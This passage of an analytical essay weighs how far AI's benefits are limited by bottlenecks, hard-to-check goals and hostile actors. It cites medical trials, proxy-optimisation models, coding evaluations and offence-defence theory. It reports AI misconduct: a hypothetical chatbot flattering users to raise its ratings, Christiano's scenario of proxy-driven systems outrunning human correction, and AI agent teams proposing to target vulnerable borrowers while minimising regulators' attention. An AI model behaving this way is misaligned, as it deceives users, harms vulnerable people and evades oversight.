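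Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps, and a pooled analysis suggested a modest benefit. But Hong and colleagues added that analysis after the trial, and its margin of error included zero benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things as well as read about them. The AI models also made mistakes on some tasks, so manual skill wasn't the only bottleneck. Better models might avoid some of these mistakes, but the trial can't show how much that would help.

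More direct evidence on treating illness comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda uses AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while clinicians type notes and warns them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

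A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool improved patients' health, although the tool appeared safe. But a panel of Kenyan doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

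These results fit the software study, since AI improved decisions more clearly than it improved patients' outcomes. But treatment failed for only about 2 in 100 patients without the tool, so even a perfect tool could have prevented only those 2 failures. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A 14-day trial can also miss slower benefits. One clinician said the tool prompted her to check a baby's heart, which led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

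Penda's results have also depended heavily on things other than the model's intelligence. In 2019 and 2020, the company introduced simple decision trees with no AI, alongside other quality improvement efforts. Within a year, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The first version of AI Consult reached only about 60 per cent of visits because clinicians had to ask for its advice. They also sometimes ignored correct advice. Penda found that feedback had to come before the clinician explained the plan to the patient, because changing the plan afterwards was awkward. Korom and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in medical AI is now putting models to use rather than improving them.

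### Feeding people

Food production faces similar delays. Amodei hopes that AI will bring about a second Green Revolution, like the twentieth-century rise in crop yields, through better crops and more efficient supply chains. This is one of his guesses about the developing world in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Suppose a plant breeder spends a year planning which plants to cross and then needs six annual harvests to test the results. Making the planning 100 times faster cuts the total from 7 years to 6.01. Also growing two harvests a year in a greenhouse would cut it to 3.01 years, so the greenhouse saves about three times as much time as the faster planning.

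A better crop still has to reach farmers, and the food has to reach people who can afford it. Intelligence could help with this too, for instance by planning deliveries. But the result also depends on roads, prices and governments, which vary so much from place to place that the same AI could end hunger in one region and do little in another.

### Finding ways round the limits

Sceptics can argue that chaos, institutions and distribution will keep limiting what intelligence can do. Amodei accepts part of this. He is somewhat sceptical that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the problem of running a centrally planned economy without the information that market prices provide. He suspects that an economy behaves a bit like a chaotic system, and he doesn't think governments would or should hand economic policy to an AI anyway. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, however, suggested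 to him that companies such as Walmart and Uber may already be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole American economy and finds that weak links greatly delay the gains from AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in a preliminary version of the model, output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. In the model's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation.

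Both sides can agree that weak links exist and still disagree about how long they will last. Jones and Tonetti think automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. A task stops being a weak link once a good enough machine can do it, so the forecasts depend heavily on how soon machines take over the slowest tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. By contrast, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) predicts a lasting role for human labour, but partly because it assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, which is the point in dispute.

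Amodei replies to the sceptics that some limits loosen over time. Intelligence might help scientists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the accelerator that produces the missing data. It might also help reform the clinical trial system. He therefore expects other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less later, though physical laws will stay fixed.

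Distribution is a good example. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it, so health workers have to keep reaching the same patients. A vaccine that people need only once would make eradication much easier. Scientists could in principle also release mosquitoes with an engineered gene that spreads through the wild population and wipes it out, which would take one or a few central actions instead of millions of treatments. But they would need permission from governments, so part of the distribution problem would become a political one. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

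One critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks Amodei is still too cautious. For most of the bottlenecks, the critic doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed them up or get round them. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks trials must always take eight years. But Amodei claims only that getting round the bottlenecks will take time, and being unable to rule out a shortcut is weak evidence that an AI will find one soon.

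The critic's case would be stronger if AI systems could quickly make themselves much smarter. Amodei thinks they probably will improve themselves, but he expects this to affect other fields less than people imagine because extra intelligence runs into the same limits. AI research could have bottlenecks too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, data and computing power for experiments, and argues that whether any of them slows progress depends on how easily other inputs can replace it.

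Limits are also easier to get around for some goals than for others. Someone who wants to know the weather on a particular day next year can't avoid the fact that weather is chaotic, because the forecast is the goal. A farmer who wants to protect a harvest from storms doesn't need the forecast, because she can plant sturdier crops, build shelters or store grain from good years. Greater intelligence helps more when there are many ways to reach a goal, because the agent can look for the one with the shortest unavoidable delay.

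## Why checkable goals gain more

An agent can only choose the best route to a goal if it can tell which attempts are getting closer. This is easy when the goal is checkable, meaning that a simple, reliable test shows whether someone has achieved it. For example, a programmer can run tests on a program, and a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. There is no such test for wise advice, and its effects may take years to appear.

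Checking first matters in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which developers let a model attempt a task many times, score the attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A computer can test thousands of programs in the time a person needs to read one, so developers can get this feedback much faster for coding than for advice. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that such training may make AI better at tasks a computer can score than at other tasks.

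Checking also matters after training, when a model can produce many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of its answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect check, the top-scoring answer has an average quality of 1.54 when there are 10 answers and 3.24 when there are 1,000. If the score also includes random error that varies as much as quality does, those averages fall to 1.09 and 2.29. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 therefore raises the average quality of the chosen answer by 1.70 with a perfect check and 1.20 with a noisy one.

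The gap between the score and the true quality also grows with more search, from 1.09 to 2.29, because a high score can come from a lucky error as well as from good work. More search still helps in this example, but it may not in others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) discusses metrics that can help people improve a system but become useless or harmful when optimised too far. A chatbot trained to please its users might first learn to give accurate answers, because users like them, and then learn to flatter, because flattery raises its ratings more easily than further accuracy would.

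### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this asymmetry could change the direction of a whole society. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), he predicts that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A campaign can use trial and error to find messages that persuade voters, but it is much harder to use trial and error to help voters decide which candidate would bring about the society they want. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

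Christiano expects that people will at first notice when a measure goes wrong and improve it or add restrictions. As systems become more complicated, this becomes too hard for human reasoning and has to be done by trial and error, again guided by something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals together work against large-scale attempts at reform.

This could happen without anyone building a murderous AI. In the comments on the post, Christiano said developers could probably train systems to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, which would rule out killing people. But the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because recognising the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for any human.

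Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that this stage would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by click-maximising websites. If they could no longer undo such harms, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the stage could be short, but he focused on it because it might be people's last chance to change course. His median prediction was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

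Schools and companies chased easily measured targets long before machine learning, and those targets haven't crowded out everything else people value. Christiano's argument therefore depends on AI widening the gap faster than people can correct it. The bell-curve example gives some reason to expect a wider gap, but it doesn't show how quickly people would respond.

### Philosophical competence

Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* introduces a conversation with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, about whether the wisdom of the best AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai worries especially about philosophy, and argues that we understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does. If so, it should be easier to train an AI scientist than an AI philosopher, because we have a better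 idea of what to reward.

A lag would matter if new technology forced people to make philosophical decisions before they were ready. In his comments on Christiano's post, Dai imagined groups settling space with AI's help and each building its own utopia, some of which turn out to be terrible. He also worried that AI systems might permanently adopt a mistaken version of human values, partly because fixed values would make it easier for them to merge. Christiano considered these problems separate from the one he was describing.

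Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It suggests that AI could plausibly mimic whatever allows people to know philosophical truths, so upgraded versions of current models might make competent philosophical decisions. Superintelligent systems might also become good at philosophy by default. Other critics of Dai point out that AI's prospects in philosophy depend a lot on what philosophy is. If it is meant to clarify language, as Wittgenstein thought, language models already do something similar and companies have strong reasons to improve them. If it is meant to build general theories, the commercial incentive is weaker, unless a lack of philosophical progress starts to hold up science or technology.

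Mimicry could probably bring AI close to the level of good human philosophers, but it seems less likely to take AI far beyond them, because that requires some way of telling which new arguments are better. Programmers can test a program that no human could have written, but philosophers have no similar test to use when they disagree about a new argument.

### A model of neglected features

A goal that is hard to check might improve more slowly than others, but it can also end up worse off than before, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world but gives a robot a proxy goal that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L.

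The model assumes that the person always prefers more of each feature and that the proxy always rises with each feature it includes. It also assumes that the features compete for limited resources. A cost function C rises with every feature, and only states of the world where C is no greater than 0 are possible. Each feature has a minimum value, and the robot keeps optimizing the proxy until it reaches its maximum.

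Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its lowest value, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, with 0 as the lowest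 value of each feature.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Spare attention used up | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Further optimisation | 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while true utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting level. Someone who watched only the first half would conclude that the proxy was working well.

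The model depends on the assumption that the goals share resources. If diversity and well-being didn't use the same attention as revenue, the robot would have no reason to reduce them. The model therefore fits a website better than mathematics, where proving more theorems doesn't directly make anyone's advice worse. It could still apply if mathematicians and advisers competed for the same computers or funding.

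A second theorem shows that the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help ensure this, because the more of a feature there is, the less an additional unit adds to utility relative to the resources it uses.

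### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail. Neth illustrates this with a world that has only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit the world to states where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each. A robot that maximises only happiness ends with 4.25 happiness and no beauty.

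The robot lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 when it starts with 3 of each. When it starts with 2 of each, it raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, even though the world satisfies compactness. Beauty can't fall below 0, which limits the damage. The second theorem proves only that optimisation would be disastrous if a neglected feature could fall far enough, which may not be possible in the real world.

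Neth also thinks compactness excludes too many reasonable values. Compactness requires utility to keep falling as the world gets worse, so it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, at least one neglected feature is above its lowest value in the best possible states, so maximising the proxy never produces the best outcome. Under the stronger Actual Balance, some neglected feature is above its lowest value today, and any possible state with that feature at its lowest would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

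The example satisfies Actual Balance when it starts from 3 of each feature but not when it starts from 2 of each. So whether a proxy does more harm than good depends partly on how good things already are. A very poor country might gain from maximising GDP alone, while a country that already has clean air and plenty of leisure has more to lose. Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already "at least somewhat well-rounded".

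Both conditions describe long-run outcomes, not how soon the harm begins. They also apply only to some kinds of proxy. For example, the model doesn't cover a proxy that includes every feature but gives them the wrong weights. Neth cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found a similar pattern of over-optimisation in experiments that trained AI on a simplified reward.

The obvious remedy is to change the proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, this can even lead to the best possible state. The person repeatedly gives the robot a new proxy containing the features where extra resources would currently add the most and the least value, while the robot keeps all the others constant. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every feature and its importance, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He suggests stopping whenever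 things start to get worse, which requires much less information. But people may not notice the harm in time, especially if it is delayed or has several possible causes.

### Evidence from mathematics and code

AI can improve quickly when answers are easy to check, as it has in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 per cent, and scores have risen sharply since.

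This doesn't prove that checkability caused the improvement, since AI has also improved at many things that are hard to check. A better test is to judge the same work automatically and by human review. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all the relevant tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found that none was ready to use. The code often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that even the submissions that passed needed another 26 minutes of work on average.

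That study was small, and its reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. The maintainers were inconsistent, accepting only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, they would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

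Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. They also seemed to improve more slowly from one model to the next, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are compared. Code quality improved, most noticeably between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study. Models therefore seem to be getting better at the harder-to-check part of programming too, though from a lower starting point.

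METR warns that the gap may not reflect a lasting limit on what AI can do. Human programmers usually get feedback and revise their work, while each model had only one attempt. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems with style.

### Evidence from open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a goal that is much harder to check. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful computers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

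The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed computing problems, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but abandoned them after small or artificial tests. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem inside a model, failed, and concluded that no such method would work, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".

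Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which tended to replace exciting claims with negative results when the evidence was weak. The agents' main failing was poor judgement about which results were worth pursuing. This fits the idea that skills that are hard to test lag behind, but it isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because the agents don't seem to have gamed their scores.

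Two papers are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A second experiment on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same failures. But open-ended research differs from a coding exercise in length and difficulty as well as checkability, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed to the failures.

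### Teams of AI agents

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on an Anthropic research blog, compared single AI agents with teams of agents that divided up the work. The ten consulting tasks and two software tasks had both business and ethical goals. In one task, a team had to build a news recommender that attracted many views while limiting misinformation, much like the website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

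The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics than single agents across all 12 tasks. When a bank asked for more profitable loans, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. A team running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. It proposed identifying customers in low-income areas, automatically refinancing their loans, and minimising attention from regulators.

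In the software tasks, each agent worked on its own part and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. Some consulting agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. Checkability may be part of the explanation, because an agent can more easily tell whether it has finished a financial forecast than whether the whole plan is fair. Shen and colleagues didn't test this directly. They were able to score ethics as well as business success, and they chose tasks where the two conflicted.

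The ethical gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. Developers can therefore improve results on a neglected goal by paying attention to it, at least in situations similar to those they test.

### Can AI judges close the gap?

Instead of relying on simple tests, developers can ask another AI to judge an essay or a research paper, often using a rubric (a list of qualities to look for). METR notes that if AI judges work well on messy and subjective tasks, the gap between automatic scores and human judgement is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

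Better AI can also help repair existing tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects can reject correct solutions because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. It adds that such flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is some of the best recent evidence about AI judges. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that was given only the finished document and a conference review form. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the same faults as the human experts. For instance, it pointed out that six hand-designed measures had failed, but that this didn't show every measure would fail. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research could lead to rapid progress through reinforcement learning.

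But both papers were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their experiments. When a different AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

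A judge's score is also a proxy. A judge may be accurate about ordinary papers but much less accurate about papers from a model trained for months to score well with that judge. Several days of revision optimize for the judge's score far less than training does, so the experiment provides little evidence about this risk. Several judges would help if they made different mistakes, but Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody knows how to measure.

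AI judges will probably help most in areas like documentation and code quality, where experts largely agree on what good work looks like and can see its faults by reading it. Developers can correct an AI judge's mistakes in these areas by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. This will be much harder with the philosophical questions that worry Dai, because experts disagree about the answers.

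## When hostile gains cancel benevolent ones

Bottlenecks and missing tests slow progress even on goals that nobody opposes. A goal with an opponent has the further problem that the opponent may be getting smarter too. But even a smarter opponent can't take back a benefit people have already had, such as a meal they have eaten. A hostile agent cancels a gain only if it deliberately destroys something people still depend on, such as next year's harvest.

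Suppose a region grows 1,000 tonnes of grain a year and raiders burn 10 per cent of it, leaving 900 tonnes. AI then helps the farmers double their harvest and helps the raiders plan their attacks. To leave people with no more food than before, the raiders would have to burn 55 per cent of the larger harvest. If they burn only 30 per cent, people have 1,400 tonnes and are much better off, even though the raiders now burn six times as much grain.

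The outcome therefore depends on whether AI helps the raiders more than it helps the guards, and on the raiders' motives. Few people want to burn grain for its own sake, although some might threaten to do so to win concessions.

### Is harming easier than benefiting?

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it could be dangerous to make people cleverer with drugs, implants or genetic changes. John Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) lists their main claims. Causing great harm is much easier than doing equal good. Scientific progress, which cleverer people would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do this, a population as large as the world's is bound to include some. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their warning that we may soon reach the point where "a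 single satanic character could eradicate all life on Earth".

Harris found the claim that harming is easier than helping "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving a car into a crowd, but hardly any of them get the chance to save that many. Lives have to be in danger before anyone can save them. People in rich countries can save hundreds of lives by donating to effective charities, but only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built the charities.

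Harris also pointed out that a vaccine can go on saving lives indefinitely. Persson and Savulescu answered that eradicating smallpox took ten years of work in every country, whereas a deliberate release could cause a global epidemic much faster. Spreading an infection also takes less medical knowledge than developing a vaccine.

Persson and Savulescu also argue, more abstractly, that a life is like a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed but stands only if most of the cards stay in place. Killing someone is enough to take away their whole future, while saving them once is only one of countless things they need to have one. But Persson and Savulescu define a benefit as making someone better off than they would have been without the action. By this definition, saving someone who would otherwise have died gives them their whole future, just as killing them would remove it. The analogy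 does show that there are usually more ways to break something than to keep it working.

Even if harming is easier than helping, greater intelligence may do more for helpful goals. Suppose an agent can achieve 80 per cent of a harmful goal and 20 per cent of a helpful one. If getting smarter raises these figures to 90 and 60 per cent, harming remains easier, but the helpful goal has gained four times as much. Some harms, such as driving into a crowd, take little intelligence. If spreading smallpox also takes little knowledge, while developing a vaccine takes a lot, extra intelligence might do more for the vaccine.

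Persson and Savulescu's case therefore depends mainly on their claim about small groups, which resembles Amodei's worry that AI could give would-be attackers the skill to release a plague.

Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), thinks they overlook the risks of not becoming smarter. Cleverer scientists might find a way to deal with climate change that would otherwise come too late. She also objects to the 2008 paper's comparison of scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. The gain may be small for people who already live well, but it could be very large for those facing disease or crop failure. Harris goes further and, according to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, sees cognitive enhancement as our best defence against disaster.

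Fenton also rejects the suggestion that one person's enhancement is usually bad for everyone else. She follows the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argues that people often gain more from being smarter when others are smarter too. A scientist with brilliant colleagues, for instance, can build on their results.

Persson and Savulescu say their critics make them sound more hostile to science than they are. In 2008 they concluded that progress is worse in one respect, not overall. They later speculated that it became worse overall about half a century ago, when people acquired the means to destroy all life, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. But they don't want to stop cognitive enhancement, because finding biological ways to make people more moral may require cleverer scientists.

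### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Persson and Savulescu use the term "Ultimate Harm" for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Harris replied that a good person could save the world as quickly as an attacker could destroy it, by killing the attacker. Persson and Savulescu answered that this would save the world only until the next attacker came along.

Bostrom generalises this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. A black ball is a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. In his best-known example, "easy nukes", he asks what would have happened if anyone could easily have made a nuclear weapon, which in reality requires materials and facilities that few groups can obtain.

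Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation almost certain unless society changes fundamentally. In what he calls the present "semi-anarchic default condition", governments have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a devastating weapon.

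Even if very few people would use such a weapon, their rarity might not protect us. As a rough calculation, if one person in 100 million would use it, a world of eight billion people contains 80 of them. If each makes one independent attempt and the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 55 per cent. Stopping 99.9 per cent lowers the chance to about 8 per cent. If a single success destroys civilisation, the good that billions of other people do with the same technology can't compensate.

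This is the extreme case because a single technology with no adequate defence can make a world vulnerable, even if intelligence usually helps defenders more. The order in which technologies arrive would also matter, since a vaccine platform or a detector developed in time might make an otherwise catastrophic technology manageable.

Bostrom proposes much stronger preventive policing and global governance as protection. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. A government that can watch everyone could become a tyranny that nobody can remove. Intrusive surveillance might also radicalise more people into wanting to destroy things. These objections count against the remedy more than the hypothesis, because a world could be vulnerable even if every available protection were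 terrible.

### Does history show a stable balance?

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that this balance hardly ever moves, which would make fears about AI look less urgent. Part of the evidence is a graph of death rates from conflict, which shows no obvious long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons.

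*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the missing trend suggests some kind of stability, but finds it less reassuring. The graph uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large changes look small. More importantly, deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. An overwhelming attacker may win quickly and kill few people, while two well-defended armies can fight for years. Nuclear missiles are extremely hard to stop, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

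*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears that attackers will gain a lasting advantage over defenders to predictions that the world would run out of oil. When oil became expensive, people had more reason to find new supplies and use less. Cheaper attacks could similarly give people more reason to invest in defence. This seems plausible for burglary or ordinary hacking, where victims can learn from repeated losses. The argument is less reassuring for Bostrom's black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, because nobody could respond after the first one.

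### When more investment helps attackers, then defenders

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides invest more, the growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Earlier researchers often described the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is 3 to 1, and the same attacker would presumably need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead use a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They can then increase A and D at a constant ratio and see whether F rises or falls.

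For example, if a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an attacker can go round the wall. With twice the money, the country can close the gap, even if the attacker's budget also doubles. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France had this problem in 1940, when the Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

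In their model of an invasion, the front has 10 points, and each side can place at most one unit of troops at each point. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers concentrate. Each unit of defenders destroys two units of attackers. If both sides have one unit, the attackers send all of it to one point, lose 0.2 to the 0.1 defending there, and get 0.8 through. With two units each, the attackers get 1.2 through. With four units each, this falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero.

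The pattern appears because attackers exploit gaps that defenders eventually fill, and it does not depend on attackers running out of ideas. It requires that full defensive coverage of a point stops attacks there, and that enough investment covers every point. At lower investment, some points must remain exposed, and a successful attack on any one of them must make a real difference to the overall result.

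Missiles fired at a warship probably don't fit this pattern. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, two of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors on average, and 20 of 100 get past 100. The defenders could reverse this only by launching so many interceptors that they would start to get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, because drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, but they aren't sure.

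They leave attacks with pathogens for future work. In principle, vaccination could cover everyone, much as troops can cover a front. But the basic model has only one round, so it leaves out defences that eventually reach everyone, but too late.

A larger offensive advantage isn't always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how many weapons to build and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst in the middle, where peace requires expensive armies and wars are large when they happen. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. This comparison wouldn't hold for a weapon that could quickly kill most of the population.

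### Ten hidden flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe also apply their idea to software. Both attackers and defenders look for flaws in a program. A flaw that only the attacker has found is called a zero-day, because the defender has had no time to fix it.

Suppose a program has 10 flaws and each side independently finds each one with probability *p*. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. The chance that a particular flaw meets this condition is *p*(1 − *p*), so the attacker's overall chance of success is

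1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

Smarter tools on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later. When *p* is 0.1, neither side finds much, and the attacker succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. When *p* is 0.5, the success rate rises to 94 per cent, because both sides find about half the flaws but rarely the same half. When *p* is 0.99, it falls to about 9 per cent, because the defender usually finds every flaw.

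This calculation assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before anyone can exploit it. The table shows what happens when fixes are slower, and when the attacker needs to combine two flaws instead of using one.

| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes 80% in time | Defender fixes none in time | Defender fixes all, attacker needs two flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
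| 0.1 | 61% | 62% | 65% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 97% | 99.9% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% | Almost 100% | 0.4% |

Slow fixes greatly weaken a defender with excellent tools but hardly affect one with poor tools, who knows about few flaws anyway. A defender who finds 99 per cent of the flaws but fixes only four-fifths of those in time still loses nine times out of ten. Fixing is often the slow stage, because someone has to test the repair and every user has to install it. Layers of security help a great deal, as the last column shows, provided that one flaw doesn't get the attacker through several at once.

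If the program has 1,000 flaws instead of 10, an attacker with a *p* of 0.99 is almost certain to find one that an equally capable defender missed. Both sides would need a *p* of roughly 0.9999 to bring the risk back down to about 9 per cent. The attacker's chance still starts to fall once *p* passes 0.5, but it stays close to 100 per cent until the defender has found nearly every flaw.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. AI makes this harder by helping programmers write much more code, though it could also help them write safer code.

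The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, by contrast, makes the model understate defenders' chances. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws. If they always found the same ones and the defender fixed them at once, the attacker would never succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, even though their basic model favours the attacker at first.

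### Evidence from cybersecurity
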